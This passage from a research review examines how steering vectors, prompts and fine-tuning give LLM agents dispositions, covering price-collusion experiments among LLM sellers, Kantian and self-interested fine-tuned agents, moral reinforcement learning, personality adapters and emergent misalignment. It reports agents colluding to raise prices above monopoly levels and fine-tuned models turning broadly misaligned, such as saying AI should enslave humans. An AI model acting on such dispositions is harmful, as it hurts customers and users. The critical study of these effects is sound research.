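| Told to collude | $1.782 | 0.611 |
| Told to avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a warning about penalties | $1.957 | 0.211 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's account of cartels | $2.068 | 0.013 |
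| Default prompt, steering strength −50 | $1.494 | 0.013 |

The last two rows have the same profit gain, but customers paid 57 cents more per unit in one than in the other. The Wikipedia prompt made the sellers charge more than a monopolist would, which hurt them as well as their customers. An experimenter who recorded only the profit gain would wrongly conclude that the prompt had restored competition.

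The same thing can happen without any instruction about collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a market of this kind. When all four ran on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the average profit index was −0.15, yet in 14 of 20 runs prices were far above the monopoly level. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside the profit index and classifies every run, for example as near-competitive, near-monopoly or overpriced. Any study of prices in a controlled population could easily do the same.

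The prompts appear to have failed because of a weakness in the small DeepSeek model. When Riemer and colleagues gave the instruction to avoid collusion to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the average price was $1.474 and the profit gain was zero. The comparison with steering is also not quite fair, because the vector came from many thousands of simulated outcomes in this same market, while the researchers wrote the prompts by hand. A fairer comparison would use a prompt tuned on outcomes, like those in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), where a shared instruction starts blank and is revised after each round of markets. Fine-tuning is a third option, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tests in a similar two-seller market.

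### Steering some of the sellers

The runs most relevant to population experiments are those in which Riemer and colleagues steered only some of the sellers. For each mix of steered and unsteered sellers, they applied the seven steering strengths and calculated the correlation of strength with average price and with profit gain. The p-values are in parentheses.

| Sellers steered | Correlation with price | Correlation with profit gain |
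|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.870 (0.011) | 0.925 (0.003) |
| 2 of 2 | 0.951 (0.001) | 0.974 (<0.001) |
| 1 of 3 | 0.543 (0.208) | 0.488 (0.266) |
| 2 of 3 | 0.847 (0.016) | 0.822 (0.023) |
| 3 of 3 | 0.919 (0.003) | 0.914 (0.004) |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that steering only some of the sellers still works, but less well, because the steered sellers have less influence on the market. That is plausible, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a response. It is high whenever the seven points lie close to a rising straight line, even if that line is nearly flat.

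If the profit gain in one market rises evenly with steering strength from 0.40 to 0.46, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the gain barely changes. If the gain in another market is zero at the four lowest strengths and 0.8 at the three highest, steering has a large effect, but the correlation is only 0.83. The figure of 0.822 for two of three sellers could come from a jump like this, a noisy slope, or a small effect.

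The correlations are also uncertain because each rests on only seven points. By the usual approximation, the true correlation is between about −0.4 and 0.9 when one of three sellers is steered, and between about 0.2 and 0.97 when two are. The non-significant result for a single steered seller is therefore not evidence that steering one seller in three has no effect, or that steering a second is what produces one.

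Finding a threshold requires the average price and profit gain at one fixed strength for every number of steered sellers. With two sellers, the published profit gain is 0.442 when neither is steered and 0.013 when both are steered at a strength of −50. If each steered seller contributed equally, the gain with one would be about 0.23. If a single competitive seller were enough to break up high prices, the gain would be close to 0.013. At a strength of 50, equal contributions would give a gain of 0.61 with one steered seller, but the gain might be much lower if the rival undercut the collusive seller. Thresholds could therefore differ between the two directions, and pooling all seven strengths into one correlation hides any such difference.

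With three sellers, the unsteered gain was only 0.154, so one competitive seller had little to reduce. Riemer and colleagues changed the demand formula for these markets to keep the two benchmark prices about the same. But the parameters they print would give a monopoly price of about $2.85 if everything else stayed at its default, so there is probably a misprint. Until that is resolved, it is safer not to compare gains between the two markets.

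Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report the kind of figures missing here, although they set dispositions by prompt. Their sellers, also DeepSeek-R1 models, were told to maximize profit over either a long horizon (patient) or a short one. Prices were about 0 percent above the competitive level with no patient seller, 10 percent with one and 22 percent with two. Since 10 is almost half of 22, these averages are what one would expect if each patient seller added about the same amount. Keppo and colleagues read the middle figure as a sign that differences between sellers weaken collusion, but a mixed pair also has one fewer patient seller than a pair of two patient sellers.

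Averages can still hide a split between runs, as in the example of the ten sharing agents. In Lee's markets with four DeepSeek sellers, half of the runs ended near the competitive price and half ended well above it, so hardly any had an index near the average of 0.24.

Lee also found that the mix of sellers affects whether prices settle, which is a separate matter from the average price. Markets without GPT sellers settled on stable prices in at least 14 of 20 runs, but markets with two GPT sellers out of four did so in at most 3 of 20. The sellers ran on different companies' models, which differ in many traits, so the result shows that two sellers can unsettle a market of four but not which trait is responsible. One way to identify the trait is to steer sellers that all run on the same base model.

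Riemer and colleagues also don't report which sellers earned the extra profit. Suppose a seller steered to collude charges $1.766 and its unsteered rival charges $1.669, the average prices when both sellers are steered to collude and when neither is steered. The demand formula then gives the steered seller a profit of 26.7 and the rival 34.4, which is more than the rival would earn in a perfect cartel. Lee observed the same pattern among unsteered models. Gemini sellers started and settled at the highest prices, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers in the same market. A company would therefore have a reason to let its competitor deploy the cooperative seller, as with agreeable agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

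Real markets may have thresholds too. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations which found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. In larger groups, such a threshold can become a tipping point.

### Other price scales and other models

Riemer and colleagues repeated the two-seller experiment in markets where each unit cost $3.20 or $10. The correlation with profit gain stayed high.

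| Unit cost | 1 of 2 steered | 2 of 2 steered |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.925 | 0.974 |
| $3.20 | 0.967 | 0.971 |
| $10.00 | 0.784 | 0.864 |

This counts against the simplest worry, that the vector only makes the model write numbers around $1.77 or $1.49. At a cost of $10, though, steering strength no longer correlated significantly with the average price (the correlation was 0.461 with both sellers steered). If steering changes profit but not the average price, it may be changing how closely the sellers' prices match, which would fit the steadier prices in the original market.

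The new markets seem to differ in more than scale. Multiplying every amount by 3.2 would put the competitive price at $4.71, but Riemer and colleagues report $3.69. If only this benchmark is wrong, the correlations with profit gain do not change, because profit gain is a linear function of profit and a wrong benchmark only shifts and rescales it. If demand differs too, the vector has passed a harder test than a rescaling of amounts.

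They also built vectors for five Qwen3 models, running the same 100 stretches of reasoning through each model to compute its vector. A vector from one model cannot be used directly in another because the activations have different meanings.

| Model | Correlation with profit gain | Price at −50 | Profit gain at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.685 (not significant) | $1.575 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.943 | $1.480 | −0.007 |
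| Qwen3-8B | 0.902 | $1.508 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.939 | $1.569 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.953 | $1.486 | 0.025 |

Only the smallest model did not respond to steering in an orderly way. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to the model pricing poorly even without steering. Steering cannot strengthen or weaken a seller's pricing strategy if the seller does not follow the game well enough to have one.

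Profit gains were near zero in all five models, which suggests competition, but this is doubtful for Qwen3-14B. Its sellers charged $1.569 on average, and if both had charged that price steadily, the gain would have been about 0.33. Their gain was near zero because they lost profit through uneven pricing, while customers paid almost ten cents more than under competition. The 4B and 32B models are more convincing successes because they charged within two cents of the competitive price.

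### From the simulated market to real ones

Riemer and colleagues anticipate the objection that collusion in such a market may be an artifact of its simplicity. Real sellers face uncertain demand, different costs, regulators, concerns about their reputation and often many competitors. Agents that repeatedly maximize profit in a small closed game may just be exploiting its structure.

They reply that this objection would apply to any simulation. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the demand function or can calculate how far profits exceed the competitive level. They also argue that the simulation's simplicity probably works against collusion, since real markets have stable sets of competitors and predictable seasons that make coordination easier. When they added random noise of up to 50 percent to demand, the profit gain hardly changed (0.461, compared with 0.442 without noise).

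The first reply is a good reason to run simulations, but not to expect the same numbers elsewhere. The second can be tested in richer markets, and the evidence is mixed. Fish and colleagues still found high prices with noisy demand, with unequal products and with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than their original. But in Keppo and colleagues' markets, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. With two sellers, restricting one seller's access to market data reduced the figure from 22 to 7 percent.

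Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and set one price each period. When agents instead received summaries and gave a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, prices moved toward the competitive level.

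These other studies don't steer their sellers, so they are evidence about how much a market colludes by default. Testing whether Riemer and colleagues' vector would still control prices with five sellers, or with agents that see only summaries, would require the same steering runs in those markets.

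## Self-interested and moral agents fine-tuned from utility functions

The pricing vector came from simulated profits, so nobody knows which disposition it changes. An experimenter can also start with a disposition, write it as a formula and train a model to follow it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to create a self-interested agent and a moral one. Outsiders cannot apply steering vectors to GPT-4o, but OpenAI will fine-tune it on examples customers upload.

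A utility function gives every possible strategy a number, and the agent should choose the strategy with the highest number. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* argues that this is a more explicit training target than a word such as "fairness", which people apply differently in different contexts. Once the payoffs and the agent's beliefs are fixed, the function determines the right answer, so a program can generate as many training examples as the experimenter wants.

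### The two utility functions

Let π(x, y) be the points an agent can expect when it plays strategy x and the other player plays strategy y. The self-interested agent, *homo economicus*, maximizes

u = π(x, ŷ)

where ŷ is what it believes the other player will do. The moral agent, *homo moralis*, maximizes

u = (1 − κ) π(x, ŷ) + κ π(x, x)

The second term is what the agent would earn if the other player used the same strategy. It expresses Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The degree of morality, κ, sets how much this term counts. At κ = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and at κ = 1 it considers only what would happen if everyone acted as it does. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes κ as the probability, in an imagined scenario, that each other person switches to the agent's strategy. The scenario only describes the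 agent's preferences, and the agent doesn't expect others to switch.

The moral agent gives up an advantage when it would do badly if others took the same advantage of it. Its utility function includes only its own points, so it is not an altruist.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced *homo moralis* in a 2013 study of which preferences evolution would favor. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), evolution leads to κ = 0 if individuals meet at random, but can favor a higher κ if they tend to meet their own type. The success of moral agents in a mixed population therefore depends on how agents are matched, as well as on how many of them are moral.

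### A worked example

Lu and colleagues trained both agents on the Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy specifies what to do when moving first, how to respond to cooperation, and how to respond to defection. Each agent is equally likely to move first or second.

In one of their examples, both players get R = 81 points if both cooperate and P = 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 90 and the cooperator S = 34. The agent believes that 33 percent of others cooperate when they move first, 28 percent cooperate in response to cooperation, and 11 percent cooperate in response to defection. These percentages are the average guesses people made about one another's choices in the laboratory experiment that Van Leeuwen and Alger used to measure moral preferences in *Estimating Social Preferences and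 Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*.

When the self-interested agent moves second, it always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. When it moves first, it compares

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

and cooperates. Its motive is purely selfish, since cooperating gives it a fair chance of 81 points.

For the moral agent, with κ = 0.5, each strategy's utility is the average of two numbers:

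| Strategy | Points against the expected opponent | Points against its own strategy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate first, then copy the other's move | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| always cooperate | 48.3 | 81 | 64.7 |
| cooperate first, defect when second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The self-interested agent chooses the third strategy, which earns the most against the expected opponent. But if both players used it, the first mover would always get 34 and the second 90, an average of 62. The moral agent does better by its own standard if it reciprocates cooperation.

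The top two strategies earn equal payoffs when each is played against itself, because neither player ever defects and so their responses to defection never matter. Self-interest then decides between the two strategies, and the moral agent responds to defection by defecting.

This game cannot show how moral an agent is, because reciprocating beats exploiting for any κ above about 0.07. Agents with κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.5 would therefore act alike. Teaching a model κ = 0.5 specifically requires training it on games in which the best strategy changes near that value.

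### Training examples that rule out other motives

An earlier experiment shows why the choice of games matters. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly against a program that copied the model's previous move. A selfish version received its own points as the reward, and a utilitarian version received both players' combined points. A deontological (rule-following) version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated.

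After training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish version defected, and the deontological version followed its rule almost perfectly. The utilitarian version learned to cooperate whatever the other player did, so it followed the deontological rule as reliably as the version trained on it, although its own reward did not include the rule. Tennant and colleagues then tested four other games, including one in which the players earn the most together by choosing the action that corresponds to defection. The utilitarian version kept cooperating, which lowered the total it was supposed to maximize. Maximizing the total and always cooperating usually require the same move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so training on that game could not teach the model to distinguish between them.

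Lu and colleagues dealt with this problem when they selected their training games. They drew whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100, with T > R > P > S, and calculated what agents with various motives would do. A game passed the filter only if the intended type's best strategy differed from that of every rival type, such as an altruist or an agent averse to inequality. Each agent's training set had 400 games, of which 320 passed the filter and 80 were chosen at random. Each example included a step-by-step calculation leading to the answer.

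The worked example separates four motives. The altruist in this table values the other player's points as much as its own. The inequality-averse agent subtracts 0.24 from its utility for each point it is ahead and 0.16 for each point it is behind. These weights are the average estimates for people.

| Motive | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | cooperate | defect | defect |
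| Morality (κ = 0.5) | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| Altruism | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Inequality aversion | defect | cooperate | defect |

This design aims for construct validity, meaning that the experimenter manipulates what they claim to manipulate. If the training answers fit only one of the motives considered, a model that learns to produce them is less likely to have learned a different motive.

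The filter has a drawback if the rivals include an envious type, which dislikes being behind but doesn't mind being ahead. Envy only makes cooperation less attractive, so whenever a self-interested agent would defect in all three situations, an envious one would too, and the game fails the filter. The self-interested agent always defects when it moves second, so the only games left are those in which it cooperates when it moves first. All 320 filtered examples would then have the same answer, and the model could get them right without calculating anything.

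A better filter might evaluate sets of games instead of single games. The self-interested and envious agents switch from defecting first to cooperating first at different payoffs, so a training set with games on both sides of the switch could distinguish them, even though some of those games could not do so alone.

### Did the agents learn the two preferences?

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six versions each of the Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game, with 50 runs per version. These are average rates of cooperation in the first game:

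| | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be moral | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned self-interested agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

When moving second, the fine-tuned self-interested agents reciprocated cooperation 0 percent of the time, and the moral agents did so 89 percent of the time. Prompting failed to produce self-interested behavior, as GPT-4o reciprocated every time even when told to earn as many points as possible for itself.

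However, the test limited answers to 20 characters, which left the prompted model no room to calculate. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, almost never cooperated in this game, even without fine-tuning. GPT-4o may therefore have cooperated partly because it failed to work out the payoffs. An experimenter could probably get a self-interested agent more easily from a reasoning model, though the moral agents in the same population should then run on that model too.

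The moral agent's 89 percent reciprocation rate is weak evidence of its morality, since unmodified GPT-4o reciprocated even more often. Better evidence comes from a game with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, in which a moral agent should not reciprocate under the theory. Two players who always cooperate get 45 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, they get 90 and 10, an average of 50. Each player is equally likely to be in either role, so both do better on average under a rule that has one exploit the other. The moral agent reciprocated in only 32 percent of runs of this game, compared with 90 percent for GPT-4o.

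A robustness check gives stronger evidence for this. When Lu and colleagues left out what they call identity cues, the moral agent always defected first in this game, never reciprocated cooperation and always cooperated after a defection. This odd-looking strategy is the best one under the utility function with the training beliefs, by a tiny margin, and a model that had only learned to be nice would be unlikely to find it.

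The moral agent did not always follow its utility function. With T = 90, R = 55, P = 20, S = 10 and κ = 0.5, exploiting cooperation gives slightly more utility than reciprocating it (41.4 against 41.0 under the training beliefs), but the agent always reciprocated. The gap is larger under the agent's own stated beliefs, because it expected 90 percent of others to cooperate first.

The self-interested agent made a more serious mistake. It cooperated first in every run of all six games, although its stated beliefs made defecting better in each. In the game with R = 45, it expected about half of others to cooperate whatever it did, so cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the filter caused this, because it favored games in which cooperating first was right.

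Its behavior in the other two games was further from self-interest:

- In the Trust Game, the second player chooses between R points for each player and T for itself with S for the other, exactly the choice it faces after cooperation in the training game. The self-interested agent always took the larger amount in the training game but gave it up 55 percent of the time in the Trust Game.
- In the Ultimatum Game, a player who rejected an offer got 10 points. The self-interested agent rejected offers of 15 points every time. People accepted 81 percent of such offers, and GPT-4o 54 percent.

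The moral agent also rejected 98 percent of the 15-point offers, even though a Kantian agent should accept any offer in this game. So fine-tuning produced the intended choices most reliably in the training game, and sometimes shifted the agents' choices in the wrong direction in other games. Experimenters who build populations from such agents should run the manipulation check in a game not used for training.

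Without the identity cues, the self-interested agent gave up the larger amount in only 9 percent of Trust Game runs, which is much closer to self-interest than its behavior with the cues. Lu and colleagues conclude that the cues had limited impact, but this change is too large to ignore in a study of dispositions.

### Estimating preferences from choices

The utility function also allows a check in the other direction, from an agent's choices back to its preferences. Lu and colleagues used the method that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used for people. It adds two penalties to the moral agent's utility function: α for each point by which the agent expects to be behind, and β for each point by which it expects to be ahead. It then assumes that better strategies are more likely but not certain:

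p(x) = exp(u(x)/λ) / Σ exp(u(x′)/λ)

The sum runs over all strategies x′, and λ measures how noisy the choices are. In the worked example, the moral strategy scores about 8.8 more than exploiting cooperation. The agent chooses it roughly 38 times as often at λ = 2.4, and about 3.4 times as often at λ = 7.2. The researchers fit α, β, κ and λ to make the observed choices most likely.

| | α | β | κ | λ |
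|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agent (target: α = β = κ = 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Moral agent (target: α = β = 0, κ = 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.2 |

The moral agent's κ of 0.41 is fairly close to its target. But the self-interested agent's κ is 0.17, which makes it more Kantian than GPT-4o was before training. Fine-tuning changed the self-interested agent mainly by reducing β, its apparent dislike of being ahead.

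Lu and colleagues note that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because π(x, ŷ) and π(x, x) are then nearly equal. This describes the moral agent well but not the self-interested one, which always defected as second mover and expected about half of others to cooperate. Its positive κ estimate more likely comes from its tendency to cooperate as first mover. Self-interest cannot explain that tendency given its beliefs, but a positive κ can, because in the worked example two agents that cooperate first and defect second average 62 points, while two that always defect get 38. A flaw in the training set may therefore appear in the estimate as a small degree of morality.

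The researchers treat the estimates as a summary of behavior, not a measurement of what goes on inside the model. They are right to be cautious, particularly because an agent that follows a fixed rule also gets a κ.

Human estimates vary as well. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) estimated κ at 0.26 when the experimenters described a situation neutrally and 0.23 when they described it as a market, both more than twice the figure in the table. Van Leeuwen and Alger also found that their subjects fell into two or three types, all of which combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead of others, behind them or both. Purely self-interested and purely moral agents are useful for testing a theory, but they don't resemble those subjects.

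### Self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues tested whether the dispositions carried over to other decisions, using dilemmas about self-driving cars from the research behind the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions. The car can either swerve and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill a larger number of pedestrians. Both agents and GPT-4o judged swerving to be the moral choice in every run, so this question revealed no difference between them.

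In a second study, the scenario put the agent in a car with a family member or a coworker when 20 pedestrians appeared ahead. The agent then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy each kind of car.

| Car and passengers | Self-interested | Moral | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 20.0 | 65.9 | 65.8 | about 27 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 87.5 | 67.0 | 71.4 | about 37 |
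| Protects passengers, family member | 0.0 | 7.4 | 13.8 | 46.4 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 1.4 | 2.3 | 21.4 | 41.3 |

Lu and colleagues attribute the self-interested agent's drop from 87.5 to 20 to higher personal stakes, and the moral agent's steady ratings to an impartial rule. The first explanation is doubtful because the agent itself dies in both versions if the car swerves, and its utility function gives no value to relatives. A self-interested buyer should also want the car that protects its passengers, but the agent gave that car ratings near zero.

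The average of 20 is also misleading. The ratings' standard deviation, 40.1, is the largest possible with that average, so 40 of the 200 runs must have answered 100 and the other 160 answered 0. The moral agent's ratings for the life-saving car are almost the same as GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning clearly changed the self-interested agent's answers here, but it did not make them more self-interested.

Training on games also changed other behavior. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether users can trick a model into giving harmful answers, the safety score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for "the fine-tuned model" (the paper doesn't specify whether this is the self-interested or the moral one). Fine-tuned agents in an experiment therefore differ from the base model in more than their economic preferences.

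### Moral and self-interested sellers

Lu and colleagues also put the agents in the two-seller Bertrand market, where the competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price $1.925. One prompt stressed long-run profit. The other encouraged risky exploration and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The sellers met their own type and also each other in mixed pairs. Each combination had three runs of 300 rounds, although one caption gives two for the mixed pairs. These are average prices over the last 20 rounds:

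| Pair | Profit prompt | Competition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o sellers | $1.838 | $1.528 |
| Two self-interested sellers | $1.726 | $1.475 |
| Two moral sellers | $1.639 | $1.436 |
| Mixed pair: self-interested seller | $1.656 | $1.483 |
| Mixed pair: moral seller | $1.683 | $1.490 |

Moral pairs charged the least under both prompts, and went below the competitive price under the second. Lu and colleagues regard this as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the utility function predicts the opposite. A moral seller considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. Customers do not appear in the function. With κ = 0.5, the price that neither moral seller would want to change is about $1.71, well above the competitive level. The moral sellers may have learned a broader idea of decent behavior that includes customers,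 or they may price badly. Either way, their low prices are not evidence that κ carried over to the market.

The mixed pairs make this a small population experiment, with zero, one or two moral sellers in each pair. Under the profit prompt, the average price fell from $1.726 with no moral sellers to $1.670 with one and $1.639 with two, which is close to what would happen if each moral seller lowered the price by the same amount. Under the competition prompt, the mixed pair charged more than either matched pair. About three runs per combination are too few to establish whether the sellers' effects are additive under either prompt.

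The sellers seem to respond to each other. Under the profit prompt, the self-interested seller charged 7 cents less in a mixed pair than against its own type, while the moral seller charged 4 cents more. This made the moral seller the more expensive one in the mixed pair, although comparing only matched pairs would have suggested that moral sellers are always cheaper.

If each seller had charged its average price in every round, the self-interested seller in the mixed pair would have earned 30.5 per round and the moral one 28.5. Two self-interested sellers would have earned 31.1 each, and two moral ones 28.6. An owner would therefore earn more with the self-interested agent whichever type the rival used. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners would also earn more if both chose the self-interested agent than if both chose the moral one, and the extra profit would come from their customers.

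The experiment did not pair a fine-tuned seller with an unmodified one, so it can provide some evidence about the effect of replacing a self-interested seller with a moral one, but not about the effect of adding either to a market of ordinary GPT-4o agents.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

More recent work returns to reinforcement learning but uses written dilemmas instead of games. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B, one each for utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do). Claude Sonnet 4 had worked out each framework's answer to 680 two-option dilemmas. The model wrote four answers at a time, and training reinforced those with higher rewards. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the framework's option and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also earn up to 2 points for using the framework's vocabulary.

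An and Du kept only dilemmas in which the motives led to different choices, as Lu and colleagues had done with games. Of the 171 that remained, they used 119 for training and 50 for testing. The test prompt did not mention any framework.

| Framework trained | Score before | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

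The utilitarian training clearly carried over to new dilemmas. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined, and the virtue ethics score never rose above its starting value. An and Du suspect that the base model already leaned so far toward virtue ethics that further training could not raise the score.

The scores express how strongly the model favors one framework over the other two, on a scale that magnifies differences, so 0.964 does not mean that it made the utilitarian choice in 96 percent of dilemmas. The researchers also picked the point in training where the model scored best on the same 50 test dilemmas, which inflates the results. Each dilemma has only two options, so at least two of the three frameworks must always agree. If the model refuses to kill a wounded enemy, for example, it could be following either a duty or an ideal of character. Readers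 cannot tell which from its written reasoning, because training rewarded the model for using the right words.

Reinforcement learning can also change how well an agent plays. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), agents trained on whole games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, played against models without this training. The trained agents became particularly good at working out others' roles from public discussion and predicting their decisions. How their social behavior changed depended on the reward. If a few such agents changed the outcome for a group, the experimenter would still have to find out whether the agents' goals or their skill at reading others caused the change.

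## Fine-tuning that misses its target or changes more than intended

Lu and colleagues' agents learned most of the intended choices in their training game, but fine-tuning can also leave an agent further from the intended disposition than an untuned copy, or change dispositions that the training examples don't cover. Researchers can't detect either problem from the group's outcome.

### Personality training that weakened the personalities

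Krabbe and Shi wanted agents whose personalities stay recognizable across situations. They used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving.

Most of Krabbe and Shi's roughly 582,000 training texts were forum posts by 8,675 people, each labeled with a personality type. Every post was given its author's label, so an introvert's post about lunch counted as an example of introverted writing. Forum posts aren't conversations, so they added everyday dialogues, which made up about 13 percent of the total. The dialogues had no personality labels, so the researchers trained a classifier on the forum posts and used it to predict a type for each line. They do not report the classifier's accuracy.

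They trained two adapters each for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. Every model, tuned or not, also received its assigned type in the prompt, so the experiment compares a prompt plus training with a prompt alone. Two speakers talked about who should lead a meeting, how to distribute medical supplies after a disaster, or why one of them wore no mask in a supermarket. With five pairs of types, three scenarios and 15 repetitions, each model variant produced 225 dialogues. Three language models (two from the Qwen family and one from Mistral) then marked telling passages and inferred each speaker's type. This is how often their consensus matched the assigned type:

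| | Extraversion or introversion | Sensing or intuition | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, untuned | 60% | 62% | 82% | 76% |
| Smaller adapter | 46% | 50% | 74% | 63% |
| Larger adapter | 45% | 52% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen, untuned | 53% | 60% | 79% | 73% |
| Smaller adapter | 46% | 53% | 78% | 67% |
| Larger adapter | 43% | 55% | 76% | 67% |

The tuned models were worse at playing personalities in all 16 comparisons, and significantly worse in 15. Krabbe and Shi understate this when they conclude that the models were no better.

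Agreement between the judges was also poor. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The highest value here was 0.69, and the value for sensing versus intuition was below 0.17 in every model.

Poor agreement makes the exact percentages less trustworthy, but random errors by the judges would obscure a difference between tuned and untuned models, not create one. Psychologists criticize Myers-Briggs as unreliable, which may explain why every model did badly on some distinctions. But that wouldn't create the difference either, because tuned and untuned models were assessed with the same scheme.

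The labels are a more likely cause. If posts contain little trace of their authors' types, and each post was paired with its author's type in training, then the model saw half a million examples in which the type hardly mattered, and may have learned to ignore it. The style of the data could also be a cause. One speaker said goodbye with "Love you lots!", which suits social media much better than a work meeting, and a judge might well take that as a sign of personality.

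Another possibility is that the tuned models became more realistic but harder to recognize. An untuned model probably plays an introvert from textbook descriptions, and the judges look for the same stereotypes, but real introverts may not write that way. To test this, an experimenter could give the judges real forum posts and count how often they correctly identify the author's type. To test the labels, the experimenter could train another adapter on the same texts with the labels shuffled among authors. If it did as badly as the original adapters, the models had learned nothing useful from the real labels.

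Until someone runs such tests, a population with "introverts" built from these adapters would be poor evidence about introversion.

### Emergent misalignment

The effects of training can also spread well beyond its target. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original result, first released in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. The trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

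The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

This matters for directed agents because many dispositions that experimenters want are mildly bad. A few thousand unexplained decisions to exploit a partner resemble training examples with unexplained security holes. An agent trained on such decisions might also become dishonest or hostile, and the experimenter would attribute any resulting effect on the group to selfishness.

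Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code did not cause similar misbehavior when the user in the training examples asked for it, say for teaching purposes. They infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. As a precaution, an experimenter could therefore try stating in each training example that the role calls for selfish play. This may only hide the problem, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that several countermeasures reduce misbehavior but that some of it remains in particular contexts.

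By late 2026, researchers had found the effect in many models, but its size varied greatly. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds each. The seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code with both seeds. Three others were significantly more misaligned with only one seed.

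Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, flattery and discrimination. For each behavior they report

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the model showed the behavior before training and r′ how often afterwards. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives Δ = 0.5, because it uses up half of the room that was left. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein did find that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, since most of Domingues and colleagues' datasets were not code, and bad advice seems to affect small models much more than insecure code does.

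Misalignment may have failed to spread in Qwen3.8-27B because of the model's unusual architecture, not because the model is robust. The adapters changed the attention component in only 16 of its 64 layers. If that explains the near-zero result, adapters may also work poorly for giving this model a disposition on purpose.

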